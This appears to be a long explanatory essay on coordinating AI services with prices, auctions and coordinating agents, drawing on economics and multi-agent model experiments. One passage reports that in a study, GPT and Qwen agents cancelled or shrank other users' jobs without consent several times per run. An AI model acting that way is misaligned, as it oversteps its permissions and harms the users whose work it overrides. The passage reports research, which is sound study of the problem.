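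Milgrom and Watt propose replacing side payments with a markup. Sellers receive one price, and buyers pay that price plus a fixed percentage. Everyone gets what they most prefer at the price they face, and the markup pays for any unused output. In the ten-hour example, the equivalent is to keep the price just above 1.33, run A alone and leave four hours idle, which gives up 4 of the possible 13. That is a large loss with three jobs, but in Milgrom and Watt's single-product example, the unused output is always less than the capacity of the largest producer, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the market grows. They also cite tests by Ahunbay and colleagues on European electricity markets, in which the markup method lost little value and took much less computing than a common method that relies on uplift.

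### Resources that are useful only together

Suppose a test machine has two slots. One service compares two versions of a program, so it values both slots together at 3 and a single slot at nothing. Another service needs only one slot and values either at 2. The best plan gives both slots to the first service.

No pair of prices supports this plan. The other service will stay out only if each slot costs at least 2. The pair would then cost at least 4, but the comparison is worth only 3. The bound is lowest, at 3.5, when each slot costs 1.5, so the duality gap is 0.5. At those prices the comparison breaks even and the other service would gain 0.5 by taking a slot, so it would receive the uplift for staying out.

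The slots are *complements*: having one makes the other more valuable. The hours of job A are complements too, since the first five are worth nothing without the sixth. The *gross substitutes* condition rules out complements. It holds for a buyer if raising the price of some goods never makes the buyer give up others whose prices have not changed. The comparison service violates it, because a high price for one slot makes it drop both. If the condition holds for every buyer, clearing prices exist even for indivisible goods, and a process of gradual price changes finds them, as Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2016) recount in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* It is, in a certain sense, the most general condition that guarantees clearing prices. A separate price for the pair would solve the two-slot problem, and some auctions accept bids on such combinations.

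### Prices that go round in circles

Complements can also keep prices from settling even when the right prices exist. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, described an economy of three consumers and three goods. Consumer 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2. Likewise, consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Each price rises or falls in proportion to the excess demand for its good. Every market clears if all three prices are equal.

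Suppose instead that good 1 costs 1.1 and the others cost 1. Consumer 1 is richer and buys more of good 2, so demand for good 2 exceeds supply by about 2%. Consumer 3, who needs good 1 to go with good 3, can afford less of both, so about 2% of good 3 goes unsold. Demand for good 1 still equals its supply. The price of good 2 therefore rises and that of good 3 falls. Good 2 becomes the most expensive, then good 3, then good 1 again. Scarf proved that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices both stay constant during this process. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal, so prices that start unequal can never become equal.

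In Scarf's example, prices cycle when they change continuously. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they spiral further and further from the right values when they change in separate rounds. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory market built on the same example, in which people traded directly with one another. Average prices circled in the direction the theory predicts, and they converged in versions where it predicts convergence.

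The price of compute in the earlier example cannot circle like this. Each service compares value and price on one scale, and its income does not depend on prices, so every small enough correction moves the price closer to the one that minimises the bound. In Scarf's economy, a price change also makes some consumers richer and others poorer. The same would happen among AI services if they owned resources and could spend only what they earned, as in the markets Miller and Drexler proposed. Scarf thought the example could be read as suggesting that such strong complementarities do not occur in reality. That is not very reassuring for computing, since many programs need processors and memory in nearly fixed proportions.

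Scarf noted that prices converge if all goods are gross substitutes. Goktas and colleagues instead changed the rule for updating prices. Their process makes a trial price change, measures demand at the trial prices, and uses that demand to make the actual change. It is the first process known to converge in Scarf's economy that works in rounds and adjusts each price using only the demand for that good. It also converged in simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, after a search for a suitable step size.

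### Safety in numbers

The usual reply to examples with two or three indivisible jobs is that real systems have thousands, so one badly fitting job matters little. This reply rests on the Shapley-Folkman theorem, which *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) states and proves. Roughly, when many participants each choose from a set of options, any total they could reach with fractional mixes of those options is also reachable with nearly all of them choosing a whole option. The number of participants who still need a mix depends only on how many quantities are being totalled. In the ten-hour example there is one shared resource, and only B had to be split.

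Udell and Boyd (2014) bound the duality gap in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*. For each participant, they measure how far its value function falls short of the nearest function with diminishing returns. With *m* coupling constraints, the gap is at most the sum of the *m* largest shortfalls, however many participants there are. For a company that divides one resource among many projects, they show that convex optimization can find a plan that falls short of the best plan by at most the value of the most valuable project.

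Scaling the ten-hour example up by 100 gives 1,000 hours and 100 jobs of each kind. The best plan runs all 100 A jobs, 66 B jobs and one C job, and is worth 1,432, compared with a bound of 1,433.33. The gap is still 1.33, but that is now less than 0.1% of the total, down from 10%.

But the reply works well only when *m*, the number of coupling constraints, is small relative to the number of services. It is small when thousands of services share one pool of compute. If those services must also agree with one another on thousands of file formats, deadlines and handovers, *m* grows with the number of services, and the guarantee is of little use.

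### The right price and too many takers

Although the gap is small in the larger example, no price is enough by itself to select the right number of B jobs. At a price just above 1.33, none of the 100 B jobs is worth running, so the A jobs use 600 hours, 400 hours stand idle, and the total value is 900. Just below 1.33, all the B jobs are worth running and demand is 1,200 hours. At exactly 1.33, every B job breaks even, and the price doesn't determine which 66 should run.

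Hsu and colleagues gave an example in which such ties cause large excess demand. There are as many goods as buyers, and each buyer needs only one. Each buyer values their own particular good at 1, and all of them also value one popular good at 1. (The popular good is one buyer's own good.) The lowest clearing prices are all zero, and in the best allocation each buyer takes their own good. But every buyer is equally happy with the popular good, so if they choose at random, about half of them will ask for its single unit. Hsu and colleagues also proved that on randomly drawn markets of this kind, the expected excess demand is about half the number of buyers under any tie-breaking rule, if the buyers cannot coordinate after seeing the market. The number of disappointed buyers therefore grows in proportion to the market even though the prices are correct.

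Their positive results require buyers' values to differ enough that no combination of them, some added and some subtracted, equals exactly zero. Adding a tiny random amount to each value ensures this. Under this condition, at the lowest clearing prices, the number of buyers who might ask for a good exceeds its supply by at most one, however they break ties. If each buyer needs only one good, and buyers who are indifferent between something and nothing take something, total value falls short of the best possible by at most twice the number of kinds of goods times the highest value anyone places on a good. This limit does not grow with the number of buyers.

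Hsu and colleagues also found that prices computed for one group of buyers work nearly as well for a new group from the same population, if the supply of each good is large enough. That would be useful for bounded AI services, because a service that exists for a single task could use prices computed earlier without helping to compute them.

Variety would also fix the larger example. If the values of the B jobs were spread evenly between 7 and 9, a price of 1.28 would admit 66 of them and leave only four hours idle. Many copies of one model doing the same kind of task may lack that variety.

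### Agents that react alike

Two experiments from 2026 show what can happen when agents built on the same model compete for something limited. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of a small GPT-5.4 model choose between two identical roads, over 60 rounds. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it, so an even split gives an average of 60. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each day, with ten runs for each version:

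| Daily message | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With a warning that one road would fill up, about 96% of them stayed on the other. At a typical split of 47 to 3, a single agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, and the pattern lasted through 100 rounds.

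The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, the average with the warning was 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so more reasoning did not reliably prevent crowding. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes under the same warning. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, whereas nearly all the GPT agents avoided it. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, against 80 for the agents. The prompts asked every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to second-guess the tip.

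*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by the same researchers, reports a similar failure with computing jobs. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so at most eight could succeed. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and all the agents saw the same correct record of a successful job there. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A, and about six jobs succeeded. Agents on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned towards B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, the expected number of successful jobs would have been 7.40.

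Telling agents on two of the models how many others were competing did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a number, with no explanation of what it was for, did help some of them, but only if the numbers differed within the group:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
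| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The figures are average jobs completed, out of eight. The last two columns used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. The overall share of requests to each server barely changed. Crowding also did no harm when A had room for all the jobs or when agents had a second chance to submit.

The shared signal was a forecast in one experiment and a record of past success in the other. Neither was a price, and neither changed what a choice cost. But correct prices would not have separated the agents either. The right tolls on two identical roads are equal, so drivers have no reason to prefer one road. With nine equally valuable jobs and eight places, the clearing price at both servers is the full value of a job. Each agent then gains nothing whether it chooses A, chooses B or waits, which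 is the kind of tie Hsu and colleagues describe. If B were slightly cheaper, all nine agents would have reason to go there, and only two jobs would succeed.

Identical services are a problem when their choices are all-or-nothing. By contrast, three copies of a service with the value formula ln(*x*) would each choose 4 of the 12 hours at a price of 0.25, with no tie to break. A price-setter could reduce the problem by adding a different small random surcharge to each service's price and collecting their demands before any job runs. The services would then switch one at a time, instead of all together, as the general price changed.

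This would work only if the services took the price as given. The drivers' behaviour suggests that a language model might instead treat a low price as a sign that a crowd is coming, and stay away. Another remedy, which Ezaki and colleagues suggest for the servers, would use an integrator. A coordinating AI would see all the pending jobs and assign them one by one, keeping track of the remaining capacity.

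## Who sets the prices, and is the integrator really gone?

Something has to set the prices, and it may need to see much of the work, even though prices were supposed to remove the need for an integrator, such as a coordinator that assigns jobs one by one.

In the compute example, once the price-setter has a workable step size, it needs only the total hours the services demand and the 12 hours available in each round. It needs no information about how the services divide those hours, what each service gains from them, or how each does its work.

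If each service reports its own hours, the price-setter can learn more than it needs. A service chooses the amount at which one more hour is worth exactly the price, so every reply reveals a point on its marginal value curve. Translation chose 1.00, 1.43, 1.89 and 2.02 hours at prices of 1.000, 0.700, 0.529 and 0.496, and anyone with those figures could guess that its marginal value is 1/*x*. A company that wants to keep the formulas private should add up the demands before they reach the price-setter.

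### One program sets every price

In the textbook version of dual decomposition, a central program updates all the prices. *Convergence Analysis of Dual Decomposition Algorithm in Distributed Optimization* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when this program and the solvers sometimes work from old messages, and the solvers' answers are only roughly right. If the delays are limited and the costs are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount), the process still ends up near the best plan, but the guaranteed convergence is much slower. After *k* rounds, the bound on the part of the error that more rounds can remove is proportional to 1/√*k* instead of 1/*k*, so cutting that bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds instead of 10 times as many.

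The method that George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published in 1960 gives the centre more to do. It applies to linear problems, where value is proportional to use. Suppose translation gains 2 from every hour and testing gains 3, and neither can use more than 8 of the 12 hours. A central program, the *master problem*, collects complete plans from the services, each with its hours and its value. At a price of zero, translation proposes 8 hours worth 16, and testing proposes 8 hours worth 24. The master finds the best mix of the plans it has, counting "do nothing" as a plan. It takes all of testing's plan and half of translation's, for a total value of 32. An extra hour would go to translation and add 2, so the new price is 2. At that price neither service can offer a plan that improves the mix, so the procedure stops.

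At a price of 2, every hour is worth exactly what it costs, so translation would be just as well off using none or 8 as using 4, and the master has to assign the 4 hours itself. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* demonstrates this problem for companies with several divisions. Decomposition supplies internal prices, but in many cases no prices would lead independent decisions by the divisions to the best plan for the company.

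The master in this method is therefore fairly close to an integrator. It receives the value and resource use of every proposed plan and makes the final allocation. But it does not need information about how translation works or why translation cannot use a ninth hour. GAMS's *Decomposition Principle*, a small computer model based on Dantzig's textbook, illustrates this division of labour with a central agency whose coordinator procures tanker services while a subcontractor handles all the shipping details.

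### Each owner prices one resource

In the network described earlier, each link sets its own price from its own traffic and capacity, and there is no central program. Boyd notes in *Decomposition Applications* that a data stream needs only the prices of the links on its route.

Suppose links A and B can each carry 3 units of traffic. One long stream uses both links, and each link also carries a short stream of its own. As before, each stream sends at a rate of 1 divided by the sum of the prices it faces. Then a second short stream joins link B. Once the prices settle again, the network has changed as follows:

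| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of link A | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Price of link B | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Rate of the long stream | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rate of the short stream on A | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Rate of each short stream on B | 2.00 | 1.13 |

Extra demand raises the price of B, and the long stream slows down. That frees capacity on A, so the price of A falls and the short stream speeds up. Neither the owner of A nor the short stream has any information about the newcomer.

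Links can be overloaded while the prices are still adjusting. At the old prices, B would receive 5 units of traffic after the newcomer arrives. Boyd gives a fix that also uses only local information. Each link divides its traffic by its capacity, and each stream then divides its rate by the largest such ratio on its route. B's ratio is 5/3, so the long stream drops to 0.6 and the two short streams on B drop to 1.2 each, which fills B exactly. Link A has 0.4 units of unused capacity until the prices adjust.

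This arrangement lacks one useful check, the upper bound on total value. In the network, no single owner can compute that bound because it is a sum over every stream and every link.

### Neighbours agree on a price

The solvers can even do without resource owners. *Dual decomposition for multi-agent distributed optimization with coupling constraints* (Falsone, Margellos and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which each solver keeps its own estimate of the price. In each round, a solver averages its estimate with those of its neighbours, chooses its best plan at the averaged price, and corrects the estimate according to how much of the resource it uses.

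In the compute example, the services could split the 12 hours into shares of 4 each, purely for bookkeeping. Each starts with a price estimate of 1 and a step of 0.15. Translation chooses 1 hour, which is 3 below its share, so it lowers its estimate by 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, from 1 to 0.55. Testing chooses 2 hours and lowers its estimate to 0.70, and forecasting chooses 3 and lowers its estimate to 0.85. The average is 0.70, the same price the central program reached in round 2.

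Suppose translation and forecasting can each exchange messages with testing but not with each other. If every service gives each neighbour's estimate a weight of one third and its own the rest, the averaged prices are 0.60 for translation, 0.70 for testing and 0.80 for forecasting. Their mean is still 0.70, and further rounds bring the three prices together as the steps shrink.

Falsone and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the right price even if connections come and go, as long as the network stays well enough connected over time. The proof also assumes convex costs and limits, a bounded range of options for each agent, and a feasible interior point. An agent's choices in single rounds may never settle, so it has to act on a running average of them, which it generally can't do for a job that must run in full or not at all.

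Each message contains one number per shared resource, and the agents never send their values, plans or methods. The privacy is good but not perfect, since in the first round testing could work out from translation's estimate of 0.55 that translation had chosen 1 hour. *Decentralized Decomposition Algorithms for Peer-to-Peer Linear Optimization* (Aydin and Taşkin, 2020) similarly adapts Dantzig and Wolfe's method for linear problems, so that peers who do not want to disclose their data can run it without a central coordinator.

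### What someone still has to decide

In the neighbour method, no component has complete information about the system while it runs. But someone had to set up the problem first, as in the other arrangements.

Someone decided that translation, testing and forecasting were separate subproblems, which requires some understanding of how they affect one another. Someone also listed the shared resources. The agents in Falsone and colleagues' method all start with the same list of limits, and if the list omits network traffic, averaging won't produce a price for it.

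The designer puts the values of all the streams on one scale before any price exists. Boyd's example values every stream by the logarithm of its rate, so a 1% increase in rate is worth the same to a fast stream as to a slow one. This choice is a judgement about fairness, and Boyd notes that it arguably gives "proportionally fair" flows.

If the services pay with credits, someone sets their budgets. A service whose credits have no other use will spend them all, so its hours equal its budget divided by the price. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3 credits, the services get 2, 4 and 6 hours, which is the best plan. With 2 credits each, they get 4 hours each, an equal split that is worth less. The price is 0.5 in both cases, so whoever sets the budgets decides the tradeoff between the services.

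Finally, someone has to enforce the rules, because a service that can take hours without paying has no reason to respond to a price. Resource owners may need monitoring too. Before the newcomer arrived, the owner of link A earned 1.5. If the price of B had stayed the same, the owner could have tripled the price of A and earned 1.75, with more than 60% of the link idle.

The person who chose the weights 1, 2 and 3 had to consider every service and say how much each one matters, much as an integrator would. But this person sets the rules once and does not decide every tradeoff. When the new stream joined link B, every price and rate in the network changed, but nobody had to revise a rule or even know that the stream existed.

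The reply works well for changes in amounts, such as a broken machine or a busier night. It is weaker when the structure of the work changes. Someone must put the value of each new kind of service on the common scale, and must notice when two services start to depend on each other and add a price for that dependence. A company whose services rarely change could go for months without revisiting the rules, but one that creates new kinds of service every day would need someone to revise the weights daily, and that person would be doing much of an integrator's job.

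### The cost of using prices

Even where prices would work, using them may cost more than it saves. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, regardless of any change in relative prices. Coase's explanation was that using prices has costs, because people have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The contract states only the limits, which suits work whose details nobody can specify in advance.

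Coase treated the choice between direction and the market as a matter of degree. A department store's management may assign floor space to the departments or let them bid for it. Direction has to cost less than the market transactions it replaces, because people can always go back to the market.

Bounded AI services face similar costs. Discovering a price takes several rounds, and each service may have to replan its work in every round, which can mean many model calls for a service built on a language model. Software makes contracts much cheaper to write and check, which favours coordinating by price. It helps less with work that a client cannot describe in advance. For that work, a bounded service could operate much like Coase's employee, taking instructions from a client within set limits.

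Reiter (1999), in *Coordination of Economic Activity*, separates the question of who owns the parts from the question of how they coordinate, which Coase's account treats as one. One tractor maker may buy transmissions from another firm while its rival makes its own, and both may use the same method to match deliveries to production. A company can use prices internally, and separate companies can coordinate by talking directly.

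Reiter also gives a case in which direct communication works and prices do not. A factory makes a white product from blue parts and a green product from red parts, one product in each half of the week. The customer wants one of each by the end of the week and does not care which comes first. Clearing prices exist, but at those prices neither the factory nor its supplier does better with one order than the other, so the supplier might deliver blue parts first when the factory wants to start with the green product. The factory can solve this by sending a short message saying which parts it needs and when. If the customer did care about the order, prices could settle it too. Similarly, when prices cannot coordinate a handover between two services, an integrator may not be needed, because one service can tell the other what it needs.

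Costs also affect whether the work will be split among separate services. *Economies of scope* are savings from producing several things together, as when a petrol station sells snacks at little extra cost. If such savings were large everywhere, one giant company would produce everything. Real economies have many specialised firms, partly because coordination gets more expensive as an organisation grows. By analogy, Drexler expected that calling on other services would be cheaper for an AI service than learning every task itself.

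The analogy is less convincing for AI systems than for firms. One general model can do many different tasks, and a single agent can read all the requests and compare them without negotiating with anyone. Economies of scope might also grow once systems pass some level of ability, in which case the present division of labour would be a poor guide to the future. Researchers can test at least part of this by giving the same requests to one agent or to several and comparing the results.

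### Neither an integrator nor a price

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran this comparison with up to five models on 77 scenarios in four environments. In each scenario, several users had requests that competed for something limited. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could send one another messages. The results for the two Claude models, in percent, were as follows:

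| What the users shared | Measure of success | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of the changes released, relative to the best plan | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
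| Group meal order or booking | Cases in which the outcome respected one user's special request | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

The token budget is the closest match to the compute example. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. One needed 40 jobs for a launch decision on Monday. Another wanted ten runs for a paper and said the later ones added less. The third said to drop as many routine checks as necessary, and the fourth was happy to wait until Friday. Anyone who had read all four messages could have found a sensible plan without much difficulty, since running all of the first researcher's jobs and five of the second's would have used 99 million tokens.

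Teams often failed to make such a plan. As they grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Any agent could cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. When the agents could not exchange messages, Opus 5 teams reached only 7% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 2%.

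Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. That comparison favours the lead, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good per token, while the coordinator's request ended "Do your best for everyone". Technical failures also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs from most of the versions with a lead.

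Ranking jobs by value per token until the budget runs out has the same effect as setting a price. The value per token of the last job accepted is roughly the clearing price, and an agent given this number could decide about its own jobs without a lead. But none of the conditions in the study used prices, bids or payments. The study therefore shows how much worse teams did with neither an integrator nor a price, but not how well a team with prices would have done.

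Prices would probably have helped most with the token budget. The jobs there started automatically, so an inactive agent's jobs used tokens anyway. A platform that charged for tokens and held back unpaid jobs would have kept those jobs from running by default. Prices would have done little for the meal orders and bookings, where the main problem seems to have been unread messages. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the request in view only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed cases and made agents read their messages before checking out, 73% of Opus 5's cases and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference.

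The software release is the most direct test of whether rules decided once can replace an integrator. In the hardest scenario, four proposed changes to a program shared one test machine, and there was time for only three. The team achieved 65% of the best plan's score with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 79% with each. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the team's scores to 38% and 44%. When the agents instead had the release manager's priority list and no lead, Opus 5 teams reached 97%, though the coordinator they outscored did not have that list. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67% with the list, but 95% when a further rule required the owner of the last change on it to stand down. That rule lowered Opus 5's score to 83%. These versions had at most five runs per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain.

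## What do auctions add when each service knows only its own costs?

Dual decomposition reaches the best plan only if every service asks for the hours that suit it best at the announced price, but services with different owners may gain by asking for other hours.

The owner of the forecasting service, for example, could program it to respond to prices as though its multiplier were some number other than 3. If translation and testing stay honest, the 12 hours of compute clear as follows:

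| Multiplier forecasting acts on | Hours it gets | Value to forecasting | Payment at the clearing price | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 4.58 | 4.57 | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| 3 (true) | 6.00 | 5.38 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 6.24 | 6.00 | 0.24 |

If services don't have to pay the price, they do better by exaggerating their needs. When forecasting exaggerates with a multiplier of 6, it gains 0.86 and the other two services lose 1.22. Real payments remove this incentive but create an incentive to ask for too little. By asking for less, forecasting lowers the price of each hour it still buys from 0.50 to 0.40, which leaves it better off even with fewer hours. The total value of the three services falls from 8.84 to 8.67.

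*Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* draws the same distinction for a family of mechanisms that set a single clearing price. These mechanisms reach the best allocation if participants are *price-taking*, meaning that they ignore their own effect on the price, but generally not if they are *price-anticipating* and take that effect into account. One small service among thousands has almost no effect on the price, so it has little reason to anticipate it. With only three services, or one very large one, anticipation can make the allocation worse. Auction designers address this by choosing the payment rule as carefully as the allocation rule.

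### Paying the second-highest bid

The simplest case has a single item for sale, such as one hour on a test machine. In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each bidder submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains by cases why an agent does best under this rule by bidding its true value. Suppose an agent values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. If it bids honestly, it wins and pays 7, for a gain of 3. A bid of 12 would win at the same price, and a bid of 6 would lose the item. If the agent instead values the item at 5, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, whereas with a bid of 8 it would win and pay 7 for something worth 5. The bid affects whether the agent wins but not the price it pays, and an honest bid wins exactly when that price is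 below the agent's value.

This holds whatever the rivals bid, so a bounded service needs no information about them. The rule also works in reverse, when services compete to do a job. If three services can translate a manual at costs of $4, $6 and $7, the first wins and is paid $6. Asking for more than $4 would not raise its payment, but could lose it the job.

Some language models don't follow this logic. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four underbid on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku up to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common plan was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest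 bid.

The way the auction was presented greatly affected how accurately the models bid. In one version the price rose step by step, and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in. The allocation and payment rules were the same, but average underbidding fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed-bid version, a short note explaining that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Zhu and colleagues chose models that made enough mistakes to study, and they report that more capable models already bid close to their true values.

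People make such mistakes too. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied rules that assign participants to places without using prices. Language-model agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But a rule under which honesty is always the best strategy did not consistently produce more honesty than a rule without that property.

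### Paying for the loss to others

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule extends the second-price auction to any number of items. Each bidder states what every combination of items it might want is worth to it. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each winner for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (the most the others could get without this bidder) − (what the others get in the chosen allocation)

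An example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has two items, A and B, and three bidders:

| Bidder | Bid | Receives | Most the others could get without it | What the others get | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 for A | A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 5 for B | B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 9 for A and B together | nothing | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second is worth 11, which beats the 9 from giving both to the third. Without the second bidder, the third would get both items, worth 9. When the second bidder takes part, the others get only the first bidder's 6. The second bidder therefore pays the difference, 3, and gains 2.

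With one item, the VCG rule is the same as a second-price auction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90. The third agent wins and pays 65, because without that agent the second would have won the item, which it values at 65.

Honesty is best under the VCG rule for a reason that takes only a line of algebra. A bidder's gain is its own value minus its payment, which can be rearranged as:

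(its own value + what the others get in the chosen allocation) − (the most the others could get without it)

The bidder's report does not affect the second bracket. The first bracket is the total value of the allocation, which the auctioneer maximises if the bidder reports honestly. A false report therefore cannot lead to a better allocation for the bidder.

In the compute example, translation and testing would share all 12 hours if forecasting were absent. Including forecasting leaves them 2.08 worse off, so forecasting pays 2.08 instead of the 3.00 it would pay at the clearing price. It now gains 3.30 if it reports honestly, compared with 3.12 if it acts on a multiplier of 1.85 and 2.94 if it acts on a multiplier of 6.

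*Combinatorial bidding*, in which services bid on combinations of items, also handles complements. In the earlier example of two slots on a test machine, which had no clearing prices, the VCG rule gives both slots to the service that values the pair at 3. That service pays 2, the amount the other service would have gained from a slot, and keeps a gain of 1. But this works only because the auctioneer sees every bid and chooses the whole allocation. That makes the auctioneer nearly an integrator, like the master program in Dantzig and Wolfe's method.

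### What the rule costs

The VCG rule requires bidders to value every combination of items. Twenty items can form 1,048,575 combinations, and a service might have to replan its work to value each one. Real bidders would list only the few they care about, and the auctioneer might then miss the best allocation.

It also takes heavy computation. *COALESCE* (2025), a framework for outsourcing tasks among language-model agents, notes that assigning tasks is often NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. To work out the payments, the auctioneer must also solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out. If the auctioneer settles for a slightly worse allocation to save computation, a bidder can sometimes gain by making a false report that leads the auctioneer to a better one.

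*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the computation manageable by limiting what a bidder can ask for. The system routes each request to a single language-model agent, so a fast standard method can find the exact best assignment. In simulations, the system reduced the average cost of service by 35% compared with simpler routing. Its payments encourage only the clients to be honest. Liu and colleagues assume that the agents' reported costs are honest because a central hub can count the tokens each agent uses. That is reasonable for token bills, but an agent's owner may have other costs that no hub can measure.

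Payments may not balance either. Suppose a client values a job at 10 and the only service that can do it has a cost of 6. The client pays 6, the cost it imposes on the service, and the service receives 10, the value it brings the client. Both have reason to be honest, but someone else has to supply the missing 4.

Bidders can also defeat the rule by colluding. If the first two bidders in the table each bid 9, they still win A and B. The others would then do no better if either one were absent, so neither pays anything, whereas with honest bids they would have paid 7 in total. This would work even if each of them valued its item at only 1, and the third bidder would then lose a pair it values at 9. A single owner who wanted both items could do the same by entering two services under different names, which would take little effort with software.

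*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more basic objection. The VCG rule assumes that each bidder has one definite set of values, but a language model's preferences may change with its prompt. If they do, then under any payment scheme there are prompts for which honest reporting is not the best strategy. This is a serious problem if the model forms its preferences as it goes along, but it matters less for a bounded service whose owner states in advance what the job is worth, because the model then only bids on the owner's behalf.

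### Shares in proportion to bids

The *Kelly mechanism*, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, requires much less information and computation. Each service submits one number as its bid, pays that amount, and receives a proportional share of the resource. The auctioneer divides the sum of the bids by the number of hours to get the price per hour. In the compute example, price-taking services would bid 1, 2 and 3, which leads to the best plan, just as budgets of 1, 2 and 3 credits did.

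Strategic services would bid less. Their bids would settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no service can gain by changing only its own bid. The bids would be about 0.79, 1.31 and 1.67, buying 2.5, 4.2 and 5.3 hours. Total value would fall only slightly, from 8.84 to 8.79. The owner of the computers would lose much more, collecting 3.77 instead of 6.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that users who bid strategically still achieve at least three quarters of the maximum total value. The proof assumes that each user's value function is never negative and has diminishing or constant returns, so it does not strictly apply to logarithms. The same bound holds for networks in which each user bids separately for every link.

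A case close to the limit shows where the loss comes from. Suppose one large service gains 2 from every hour and many tiny services gain 1. The best plan gives all 12 hours to the large service, for a total gain of 24. Each tiny service has no noticeable effect on the price, so they bid until the price reaches 1. The large service stops at 6 hours, because bidding for more would raise the price of the hours it already has by enough to cancel the gain. The large service then gains 12 and the rest gain 6, for a total of 18, or three quarters of the best possible.

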